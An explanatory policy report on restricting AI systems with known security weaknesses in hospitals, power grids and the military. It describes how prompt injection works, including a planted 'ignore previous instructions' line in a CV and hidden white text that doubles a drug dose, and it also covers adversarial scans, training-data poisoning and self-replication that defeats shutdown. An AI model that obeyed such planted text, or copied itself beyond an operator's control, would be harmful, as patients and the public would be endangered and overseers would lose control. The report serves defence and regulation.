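# Restricting AI systems with known security weaknesses in healthcare, energy and military systems

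## What counts as a known security weakness, and what a restriction can limit

Hospitals, energy companies and armed forces now use AI systems in work where a mistake can injure people or cut off a service that many people depend on. Attackers can manipulate or break into many of these systems by methods that the makers and buyers already know about. Governments, security agencies and researchers disagree about whether operators should be allowed to run such systems anyway, and on what terms.

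The disagreement has roughly three sides. Supporters of a *general restriction* want to keep AI systems with known security weaknesses out of critical functions until the weaknesses are fixed. Supporters of *limits by function* would allow these systems only in roles where their failure or capture cannot cause serious harm. Supporters of *adoption without special limits* think ordinary security duties are enough and AI-specific limits do more harm than good.

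### Critical infrastructure and the AI already in it

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, the economy or national security, such as power grids, water supply and hospitals. The United States recognises 16 sectors of it, including energy and healthcare. One sector covers the companies that supply the armed forces, but none covers the forces themselves, though their AI raises many of the same security problems. Knowing which sector a computer belongs to does little to show how critical it is, since a hospital's cafeteria till and its ventilators are in the same one. *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023), a paper from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, states at the outset that criticality always depends on context.

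Engineers separate the computers in these places into information technology (IT), which handles records and office work, and operational technology (OT), which runs physical processes. At an electricity company, the billing database is IT and the controller that opens a turbine valve is OT. In a hospital, patient records are IT and the controllers that keep the air pressure steady in an operating theatre are OT. The Purdue Model, a common diagram, arranges these systems in levels from 0 (sensors and motors) to 5 (business networks). CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber-security agencies, used it to map AI in guidance they wrote with seven partner agencies. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, close to the machinery. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data the operator has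 exported from the OT network.

In a power station, whether a system is IT or OT is a fair first guide to whether it can cause physical harm. This distinction is less reliable in a hospital, where a wrong dose in a patient record can kill someone even if no industrial controller is involved.

Much of the AI used in energy makes forecasts. The agencies describe a fictional case in which a model uses a generator's sensor data and maintenance records to flag a likely failure 30 days ahead, with a target of 25% less downtime. They name a modest risk, that the company might replace a part too early. Equipment vendors also build models into their devices, for instance to predict changes in grid frequency, and some modern controllers run small models that balance load or detect anomalies on the spot.

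Hospitals use image-reading software that flags suspected tumours and, increasingly, LLMs. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle in Health Systems* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists medical scribes, which draft a doctor's notes, and triage tools for emergency departments. Armed forces use models to search drone and satellite images and to propose targets to commanders. In any of these settings, more harm is possible when the system is an *agent*, which takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages, as well as giving answers.

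### Software vulnerabilities and model-level weaknesses

A software vulnerability is a flaw in ordinary code. In SQL injection, a standard example known for nearly 30 years, an attacker types a database command into a form on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by writing the query so that the database never treats the form's contents as a command. When somebody reports such a flaw in a widely used product, it normally gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and the vendor issues a patch. A hospital's security team can then check whether it has installed the patch.

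AI systems contain ordinary code, so they have these flaws as well. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, also classes models themselves as software that may have vulnerabilities "like all other software". That description is right for the code around a model but can mislead when applied to the model itself. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and has no faulty line of code that someone could find and rewrite. Model-level weaknesses lie in how the model responds to inputs, and a code patch does not remove them.

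Prompt injection is the weakness that matters most for LLMs. Someone places text in material that a model reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks an LLM to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview, and the model may do so. David C explains that a database handles commands and data differently, so programmers can prevent SQL injection by enforcing that separation. An LLM has no built-in boundary to enforce, because it receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. He thinks it "very possible"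 that nobody will ever fully eliminate the problem.

Image-reading models have a different weakness. They can be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly on purpose so that a model misclassifies them. In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) describe an attacker changing a scan of a malignant tumour in ways no eye can detect, so that the model classifies it as benign. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, includes measurements in which tiny alterations cut a model's accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI.

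Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. Someone tampers with the training data so that the finished model misbehaves, either generally or when a chosen trigger appears. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which a model became more likely to produce harmful medical text when medical misinformation made up 0.001% of its training tokens. In another experiment, by Wan and colleagues, 100 planted examples were enough to bias a model's answers whenever a particular phrase appeared in the prompt.

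Developers have defences against all of these, but results are mixed and none is guaranteed to work. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's reference work on such attacks, points out that widely used machine-learning methods lack the kind of security proof on which modern cryptography often relies.

### Known to whom, and about what?

A rule against AI with "known" weaknesses sounds precise. It isn't, because the word covers quite different states of knowledge.

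A weakness may be known in one product because somebody has tested it and shown the fault. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, did this for three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). They ran 12 clinical scenarios on each model, three times with a planted instruction and three times without. The models recommended something unsafe in 102 of 108 conversations with the instruction and in 4 of 108 without it. The team then tried the worst scenario, thalidomide for a pregnant patient, on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. The attack altered the user's own question on its way to the model, as malicious software in a browser might. An attacker who can do that is in a much stronger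 position than one who can only email the hospital, so the study is good evidence about those models under that attack but weaker evidence about attacks sent by email.

A weakness may also be known to affect a whole class of models. David C's argument about instructions and data applies to every current LLM, including one that nobody has yet attacked. Another kind of known weakness is one that criminals or hostile states are already using against real victims. CISA keeps a separate public catalogue of such flaws in ordinary software. Model-level weaknesses fit that catalogue badly because an entry needs a CVE number and a clear remedy. Vendors sometimes assign a CVE number to one route for prompt injection in one product and close it, but the weakness in the underlying model remains.

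How far a restriction reaches depends on which of these meanings lawmakers choose. If they count only weaknesses that testers have shown in individual products, the rule falls hardest on vendors whose products have been tested, and it gives other vendors a reason to avoid testing. If they count weaknesses of the whole class, the rule covers every product with an LLM in it, and a restriction that lasts "until fixed" could be permanent. If they count only weaknesses that attackers have already exploited, the rule is far narrower and doesn't protect the first victim.

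Data poisoning is hard to classify under any of these definitions. Goh and colleagues note that poisoned models score about as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital can know that poisoning happens without knowing whether its own model is poisoned.

### What a restriction can do to a hospital assistant

Suppose a clinic uses an LLM assistant that reads messages from patients, pharmacies and other doctors, looks up patient records, and can draft medication orders for a doctor to sign. Someone sends the clinic a letter with an instruction, hidden in white text on a white page, to double a patient's dose of a blood thinner. The model reads the hidden text along with the rest of the letter and may draft an order for the doubled dose. The doctor may not catch the error, especially after reviewing dozens of other drafts that afternoon.

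The mildest restriction is disclosure. The vendor has to tell the clinic that text in a message can steer the assistant's drafts. CISA and ASD's ACSC want AI vendors to go beyond the usual notices about software flaws and disclose any indication that the product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Disclosure doesn't change how the assistant works, but the clinic can warn its doctors and cannot later claim that it didn't know.

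A restriction can require testing before use. Staff or an outside laboratory fill a dummy inbox with planted instructions and count how many of the assistant's drafts change, much as Lee and colleagues compared conversations with and without an injection. The clinic switches the assistant on only if the count is low enough. NSA recommends repeating the full evaluation whenever the model version changes, which could become a heavy burden for a small clinic whose vendor updates often. A pass also covers only the attacks the testers thought of. David C makes the same complaint about filters that block suspicious phrases, because an attacker has endless ways to reword the instruction.

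Limiting what a system may do doesn't fix the weakness, but it reduces what an attacker gains from it. The clinic already has one such limit, the doctor's signature. Goh and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for a discharge assistant, which may prepare medication changes but needs a clinician's approval before it updates the medication list. How much that protects a patient depends on how well people spot tampering, and some evidence from radiology is discouraging. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, made fake mammograms by adding or removing cancerous tissue, a much cruder change than an adversarial example usually involves. The fakes fooled a diagnostic model in 251 of the 363 cases it had first classified correctly. Five breast-imaging specialists, whose only task was to judge whether each image was real, identified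 between 29% and 71% of the fakes. A doubled dose is probably easier to notice than a fake mammogram, but the doctor at the clinic, unlike these specialists, is not looking for tampering.

A tighter limit would stop the assistant from drafting orders whenever it handles outside material. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while an LLM processes information from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. A stranger who writes to the clinic cannot open an order form, so the assistant could not open one either while it reads the stranger's letter. That would prevent the doubled dose, but it would also stop the assistant from turning a patient's request for a repeat prescription into a draft order, which is presumably the job the clinic bought it to do.

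Withdrawal comes after somebody has found a flaw, as when the clinic learns of the white-text trick and turns the drafting off. The clinic can do this only if it controls the feature and can work without it. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to negotiate control over when AI features are on or off, and to keep a manual or conventional process to fall back on. NSA also wants operators to be able to return quickly to the last known good version of a model. Withdrawal over a software vulnerability normally ends when the patch arrives, but a model's previous version almost certainly shares its weakness to prompt injection, so the clinic has no good version to go back to and no obvious date for switching the drafting on again.

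A ban forbids the use from the start. It can be narrow (no LLM that reads outside messages may touch medication orders) or broad (no LLM in patient care at all), and people who argue about "banning AI in hospitals" often don't say which they mean. MITRE recommends establishing which consequences would be unacceptable before deciding whether to use AI for a function at all. A death from a forged order would surely be unacceptable, but a clumsy summary of a letter would not, which suggests the narrow ban. A general restriction is in effect a broad ban that lasts until the weakness is fixed.

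Any of these can come through a contract, official guidance or law, and existing law already imposes some of them on hospitals and energy companies.

### Why self-replication comes into it

Self-replication means an AI system makes a working, separate copy of itself on another machine without human help. To do that, it needs its own weights, a machine powerful enough to run them, and a way to install and start the copy.

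Self-replication matters here because withdrawing a system depends on the operator being able to switch it off. A clinic that turns off its assistant has no control over a copy on somebody else's server, and a copy might end up on, for example, a poorly defended hospital or utility computer. Some campaigners want governments to treat self-replication as a red line and ban it outright, and researchers have begun to test how close current systems come to it. The clinic's assistant is unlikely to copy itself, because it probably runs on the vendor's servers and has no access to its own weights. The concern applies more to agents that can run commands on a computer, especially those using open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

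## Rules that already apply to hospitals and energy systems

No general law in the European Union or the United States stops a hospital or an energy company from using an AI system because it has a known security weakness. The closest is an EU rule against selling products with known vulnerabilities, which takes effect in December 2027 and excludes medical devices. Most other rules require makers and operators to manage security risks to a reasonable standard. A regulator, an outside inspector or the company itself then decides whether a particular weakness is tolerable.

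Product laws apply to the company that sells a tool, while operator laws apply to the hospital or utility that uses it. If a utility writes its own software, there may be no seller for a product law to apply to.

### The EU's ban on selling products with known vulnerabilities

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers "products with digital elements", which means almost any software or hardware that connects to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, its Annex I, as reproduced by the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, will require manufacturers to sell such products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell the authorities about severe security incidents and about vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours.

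The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability counts as exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions", and as actively exploited once there is reliable evidence that someone has used it without the system owner's permission. A vendor therefore has to address an exploitable vulnerability before anyone has used it in an attack, but a weakness that can be exploited only in a laboratory doesn't block a sale.

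The definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include prompt injection, since it covers weaknesses of the product and not only errors in its code. A vendor whose own tests show that planted text can make its product open a circuit breaker would seem to have a known exploitable vulnerability. On a strict reading, though, the rule would make it very hard to sell any LLM product that reads outside text and acts on it, because nobody knows how to remove the weakness completely. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended this. They also left some room for a softer reading by applying the requirement "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable". A vendor could argue that nobody can exploit its product in practice because, for example, an engineer confirms every command. Regulators will have to decide when to accept that argument.

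The Act also has gaps that matter for hospitals and utilities. It excludes medical devices, laboratory diagnostics and products developed exclusively for defence. It covers only products supplied commercially, so it does not cover a tool that a grid company builds for its own control room. Software on a remote server counts as part of a product only if the product needs it to work and the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for it. Many AI tools send their text to another company's LLM, and vendors may dispute whether they are responsible for that model. Products already on the market when the main duties begin are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

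Article 5 of the Act lets member states set extra cybersecurity requirements for buying or using products for specific purposes, provided these are necessary, proportionate and consistent with other EU law. A country could try to use this provision to keep LLMs with known weaknesses out of its substations.

Medical devices have their own law, the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. It requires makers to take information security into account when they develop software and to set out minimum security measures for the networks the software runs on. Most diagnostic software also needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. A device's remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against its benefits, so a known weakness counts against a device but doesn't automatically disqualify it.

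The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 also requires larger hospitals and energy companies to take proportionate measures to secure their networks, including handling vulnerabilities and checking their suppliers' security. It contains no list of prohibited AI systems. The Commission has proposed changes to the directive, but these were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case wrote *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

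### The AI Act's security duties and their delay

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, and Article 15 contains the security duties. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, with measures against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. The law firm Lewis Silkin quotes the article's central requirement, that systems be resilient against outsiders' attempts "to alter their use, outputs or performance". This describes prompt injection well, though the article doesn't mention it by name. The article also covers inputs designed to make a model err, which presumably include planted instructions.

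Under Article 15, protective measures only have to suit the risks and the circumstances, as Lewis Silkin point out, so a system need not be free of known weaknesses. The article also sets no threshold for passing. The small models that Lee and colleagues attacked gave unsafe advice almost every time, and would surely fail any sensible reading of "resilient". It is much less clear what should happen to a vendor whose model gives unsafe advice in three conversations out of a hundred. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the article. Technical standards could provide some of the missing detail, but they are late.

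A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act because of how it is used. Annex III lists these uses, which include emergency patient triage and use as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system can also be high-risk because it is, or is part of, a product that needs an independent safety check under other EU law. Most diagnostic software is in this group.

The definition of "safety component" matters a lot for energy companies. The EU changed it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. AI that companies use only for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance, efficiency or automation does not qualify. But if a system's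 failure would endanger health and safety, it is a safety component regardless of how its seller describes it.

A model that summarises maintenance logs is therefore probably outside the high-risk category, while one that can trip a transmission line is probably inside it. This is uncertain because an older passage in the AI Act's preamble describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but are not necessary for it to function. Read literally, this could exclude an AI system that runs the grid but include one that only watches for faults. That would be a strange result, and the newer definition supports the opposite reading. The Commission could clarify this in its guidelines on high-risk systems, which were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

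None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, in force since 27 July, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers cited the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

Many existing systems will remain exempt even after those dates. If a vendor has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model until it significantly changes the design. A triage tool first sold to a hospital in November 2027 could remain on sale for years without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, a deadline that may apply to tools some public hospitals use. The exemption makes it easier for hospitals to keep tools they already rely on, but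 it also gives vendors a reason to delay redesigns, even ones that would make a tool safer.

The Omnibus also lets other laws cover some of what Article 15 requires. If a high-risk system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that Act's conditions, regulators will treat it as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. For a commercial grid tool, cybersecurity compliance under both laws may therefore depend mostly on what "known exploitable vulnerability" means. For medical devices, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product rules already give equal or better protection, and it may then limit the AI Act's duties in those areas.

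### American medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medical device off the market because of poor cybersecurity. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. Most new AI diagnostic products that qualify as medical devices probably fit this definition.

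A manufacturer applying to sell a cyber device must give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after sale. It must have processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device is secure, and it must supply updates and patches. It must also list the device's software components, so that a hospital can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects the device. The FDA can refuse to accept an application that lacks this material, and can decline to authorise a device if it finds the evidence unconvincing.

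The section requires makers to patch "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" on a regular schedule, and critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. The word "unacceptable" implies that some known vulnerabilities are acceptable. The emphasis on patches suits prompt injection poorly, because the most a maker can do is add filters or remove some of the tool's permissions. An FDA reviewer would have to decide whether those measures provide reasonable assurance.

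In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. It asks makers to address threats such as data poisoning, model theft and inputs crafted to mislead the model, but it does not single out prompt injection. FDA guidance is not legally binding, so a maker may satisfy the agency in another way.

Section 524B has two large gaps. It applies only to applications that makers submitted from 29 March 2023 onwards, so thousands of older devices remain in use without having met its requirements. It also covers only medical devices, and some clinical software doesn't legally count as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software that supports a doctor's decision can fall outside the definition if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that only drafts notes or handles appointments usually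 falls outside it too.

The main federal security rule for software of that kind is the one that protects health records under HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Hospitals must assess the risks to their electronic records and reduce them to a "reasonable and appropriate" level. The rule covers tampering as well as theft, so a hospital that knows an assistant can corrupt medication records ought to include that risk in its assessment. The hospital first decides for itself whether to use the assistant, and a regulator might not review that decision until something has gone wrong.

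### The American power grid

The high-voltage grid has mandatory security standards, called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the federal energy regulator approves them. A utility that breaks them can be fined more than $1 million per violation per day.

The requirements in the CIP standards do not mention AI. Broadly, the standards cover any computer whose loss or misuse would harm the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes. Utilities sort the covered systems into high, medium and low impact, and have stricter duties for the first two. A model that sends switching commands to a large substation would be covered, as an ordinary program would be, but a model that predicts a generator fault 30 days ahead normally would not.

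Utilities must control who can connect to covered systems of medium or high impact, record changes to those systems, and check for new security patches at least every 35 days. If a patch applies, they must install it or write a plan to reduce the risk another way. This procedure works well for software vulnerabilities, but a prompt-injection weakness never triggers it because no vendor issues a patch for the utility to assess.

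Other parts of the standards fit AI weaknesses better. Utilities must assess their more important systems for vulnerabilities at least every 15 months and plan how to fix or reduce what they find. Their purchasing procedures must also cover how vendors disclose known vulnerabilities. A utility that follows these rules should learn about the weakness and record what it intends to do about it, but it may still decide to run the tool.

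The standards do make LLMs harder for utilities to use, although for a reason that has little to do with how models can be manipulated. Utilities have to document and physically protect the machines that run their more important systems, which is difficult when a model runs on shared servers in somebody else's data centre, as most commercial LLMs do. This probably keeps more LLMs away from grid controls than concern about prompt injection does. A utility could avoid the problem by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

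The CIP standards also do not cover most local distribution networks, the lower-voltage lines that carry power to homes and many hospitals. State regulators oversee these networks, and their security rules vary.

### Federal AI policy and Montana's law

Federal AI policy in 2026 has focused much more on how attackers could use powerful models than on how they could manipulate the models that hospitals and utilities use. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, set up the main federal review. The order, which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models in a classified process and decide which are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it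 to other trusted partners.

The review is voluntary, and the order's benchmark concerns how good a model is at cyber operations. A model could therefore do very well in the review and still obey an instruction hidden in a patient's letter. The government hasn't made public whether it also tests how models respond to manipulation. An official gave no details of the framework when the administration finished it in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

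The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Agencies therefore cannot use that section as a basis for licensing, but Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the FDA keeps its power to refuse a medical device. *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, overstates the restriction when it says the order "prohibits" a mandatory licensing requirement.

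Other parts of the order are meant to bring AI into critical infrastructure faster. The order directs the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. Both measures could make hospitals safer, particularly small ones with few security staff. But the clearinghouse deals with flaws that a patch can fix, and a hospital that gives an LLM access to its network for defence also takes on the model's own weaknesses.

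The White House announced a wider infrastructure effort on 25 November (*President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). According to a wire report, EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, the White House will reorganise its cyber teams, and CISA has added more than 200 people and expects to add over 400 more. The report also describes CI Fortify, a programme meant to help operators keep essential services running through major disruptions, and Gold Eagle, which coordinates the search for vulnerabilities and widens companies' access to advanced models. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) adds that the announcement followed weeks of outages and cyberattacks. Neither report mentions a limit on which AI systems operators may use.

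A week later the government urged energy, healthcare and other industries to strengthen their systems against attackers who use AI. According to The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026), the advice centred on newer forms of encryption. These protect data from eavesdroppers but don't stop a malicious instruction in a message that a model is supposed to read.

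Six of the companies that build AI models also signed a one-page accord with the White House on 29 September, promising internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. They did not ask for immediate legislation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the accord may or may not influence the far larger number of organisations that deploy models. The article also describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress with similar requirements for risk management and independent evaluation, and a wave of state laws on transparency and incident reporting. Those state laws mostly regulate AI developers, so they don't determine which systems a hospital or power company may run.

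Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires anyone who deploys an AI system that controls a critical infrastructure facility, wholly or in part, to have a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards institute NIST. The Act does not ban any system or require operators to fix known weaknesses. Most of it protects the use of computers and AI from state interference. The state must show a compelling interest before restricting that use, and a future Montana ban on AI in power stations might have to pass this test.

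### Two tools with the same weakness

Suppose a company sells a diagnostic tool that reads a CT scan and the patient's referral letter, then proposes a diagnosis. The company's testers have found that a hidden sentence in the letter can make the tool report a scan as clear when it shows a tumour.

In the United States, section 524B is the rule most likely to stop the tool. It analyses an image, so it is a medical device, and the FDA could refuse it if the company can't give reasonable assurance of security. The company might respond by having one model analyse the scan without access to the letter, which would protect that analysis from the hidden sentence. If the company kept the original design and relied on a filter for suspicious phrases, the FDA would have better grounds to refuse the tool, but the law would not require it to do so.

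The company could also drop the scan and have the tool suggest diagnoses from letters and notes alone, with reasons that a doctor can check. This version might not be a medical device, in which case section 524B would not apply. But it could be easier to manipulate, because all its input would be text that somebody else may have written. The hospital would have to manage that risk itself, under HIPAA and its own purchasing rules.

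In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act would not stop the original tool because the Act excludes medical devices. But a notified body could withhold the certificate the tool needs if it judged that the risk outweighed the benefit. From 2 August 2028, the company would also have to satisfy Article 15 of the AI Act, unless it had already put the same model on the market.

Suppose a grid-control tool reads outage reports and weather bulletins and sends switching commands to substations, and its vendor knows that a forged outage report can make it disconnect a healthy line. At present no EU rule specifically blocks its sale, although NIS2 requires a large utility to manage the risk. From 11 December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act probably would block it, because the vendor knows about the weakness and an attacker who can get a forged report to the tool can exploit it under ordinary working conditions.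 To sell the tool lawfully, the vendor would probably have to change what it can do, for example by having an engineer check the report against the substation's own sensors before approving each command.

Article 15 would apply nine days earlier, from 2 December 2027, if the tool counted as a safety component. The article would also apply if the utility had built the tool itself, because the AI Act covers organisations that put their own high-risk systems into service. A copy bought and installed in 2026 would be largely exempt from both laws until someone made a major change to it.

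In the United States, no rule would clearly stop the grid tool. The CIP standards would require a utility on the high-voltage network to protect the tool's connections, assess its vulnerabilities and plan a response. Those protections could still miss the attack, because the forged report would arrive through a channel the utility had opened on purpose. If the model ran in a vendor's data centre, the rules on documenting and protecting machines might prevent the utility from using it. A local distribution company would usually have no CIP duties for the tool. In Montana, that company would need a risk management policy. In most other states, it could connect the tool unless the state's utility regulator objected.

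## The case for keeping flawed AI systems out

Supporters of a general restriction can build their case from six premises:

1. An attacker can learn about any weakness that the maker or operator knows about.
2. Some weaknesses have no patch.
3. A failure in a hospital or power grid can kill people, spread to other services and do damage that nobody can reverse.
4. The operator gains from the tool but does not bear the whole loss if it fails.
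5. Many operators rely on the same few models, so one flaw can hit them together.
6. Once an operator has let go of staff and manual procedures, withdrawing the tool becomes costly.

If all of this is true, keeping the tool out until somebody fixes the weakness would be safer than waiting for an attack and then switching it off. The first attack could do great harm, and by then switching the tool off might no longer be practical. Few people defend the whole argument, though, and most who accept parts of it ask for something milder than a halt.

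### What attackers can learn and use

The method of prompt injection is already public, so vendors can't keep it secret until a patch is ready, as they often can with a flaw in ordinary code. An attacker who learns that a hospital uses an LLM to read its letters already has a weakness to try.

An attacker still needs a reason to attack and a way to reach the model. Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial networks, describes groups looking for ways into critical infrastructure in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026). He writes that a group called KAMACITE spent months mapping control loops across American infrastructure. A control loop is the set of sensors, controllers and machines that keeps a physical process steady. Another group, ELECTRUM, attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016. In December 2025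 it attacked Polish energy sites, including systems that manage renewable power, a job companies now want AI to do. Lee doesn't claim that either group exploited a weakness in an AI model, but attackers who spend months learning how a plant works would probably notice a model in its control loop.

The second premise matters because a utility can tolerate an ordinary flaw for the few weeks before a patch arrives, but prompt injection may never be fixed. Even so, the premise supports keeping a tool out only if no workaround, such as removing the model's ability to send commands, is good enough.

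### Failures that kill or spread

The cybersecurity consultant Brian Levine says in an article on longform.social that critical infrastructure "runs on brittle layers of automation stitched together over decades". He fears what will happen when companies put autonomous AI agents on top.

A recent disruption to American air travel showed this brittleness, though AI was apparently not involved. On 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures at every US airport because of a communications failure at its control centres. The problem first appeared in Chicago and spread within hours, and nearly 7,000 flights were delayed or cancelled, according to Thompson in *DHS Chief Says FAA Outage Shows No Sign of Attack*. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that new technology had overwhelmed an old air traffic control system, according to Funk and Weissert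 (2026) in *Trump administration blames ‘overloaded’ systems for ground stop*.

Many people suspected that the ground stop was caused by SMART, an AI tool that recommends changes to routes and schedules. The FAA had extended it to all 22 of its main control centres three days earlier. But the agency ruled SMART out and pointed to ageing equipment (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*). In *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) nevertheless lists the ground stop among several outages that month and thinks AI-written code and poorly controlled agents are partly responsible. He cites Mullin's later remark on television that AI might be part of many of them. This is a suspicion, and for the ground stop it contradicts the FAA's finding. The episode is good evidence that a fault can spread through old, closely connected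 systems and that adding something new can set it off, but it isn't evidence that AI did so.

The planes were flying again after about four hours, but other failures last much longer. A patient who dies from a wrong dose can't be brought back, and a utility may wait months or even years to replace a large power transformer destroyed in an attack. The third premise is therefore very strong for tools that can kill someone or wreck equipment before anybody steps in, but weak for a model that predicts when a generator will wear out, since its errors mostly cost money.

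### Who pays for a failure

If a utility's AI tool cuts power to a district by mistake, the utility loses some revenue and may pay a fine, but a patient whose breathing machine stops at home could die. The utility's managers weigh its own savings against its own losses, so they could reasonably decide to run a tool that does more harm than good for the district as a whole.

Lee thinks something like this is already happening. He writes that boards, executives and investors are pushing industrial companies to adopt AI, which shortens testing and reduces scrutiny of new vendors. Nurses make a similar complaint about hospitals. National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, writes in *Risky Business* that efficiency is "a business goal, not a nursing goal". In the union's early 2024 survey of more than 2,300 members, 60% disagreed that their employer would put patient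 safety first when introducing AI. This shows how little these nurses trust their employers, but not how many patients AI has harmed.

When operators gain from a flawed AI system and the public bears the losses, governments have a standard reason to regulate, but not necessarily to keep the system out. They could instead make operators pay for the damage or insure against it. Supporters of a restriction therefore need to argue that payment would come too late or that operators couldn't afford it. The second argument is plausible for small operators. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn’t Have to Break Things* points out that the operators of critical infrastructure include one-person local water authorities. An authority that small could not compensate a town for contaminated water.

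### One flaw in many places

A flaw in an AI model that hundreds of hospitals share could harm all of them, unlike a flaw in one hospital's own software. *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, develops this argument in most detail. A handful of companies build the foundation models (large general-purpose models) that other companies build their products on, and they train them on much of the same data. The US standards institute, NIST, calls this an "algorithmic monoculture" and warns that systems that share a model may fail together. *The Invisible Backbone* concludes that an attacker who compromises one foundation model could spread the damage to many of the products built on it.

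The group's best example is Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. In July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into the official version, which had 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because the attacker had made a syntax error. But the attacker tampered with the product around the model and did not exploit a weakness in the model itself. Attackers can poison an update to ordinary software in the same way.

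Prompt injection gives stronger grounds for restriction. Researchers planted instructions in medical conversations and succeeded against models from three companies, so a hospital can't escape the problem by changing vendor. An attacker could email the same hidden sentence to a thousand hospitals at almost no cost. The effect would depend on which tools each hospital connects to its model. The sentence might change a medication order in one hospital but do nothing in another where the model can only write summaries.

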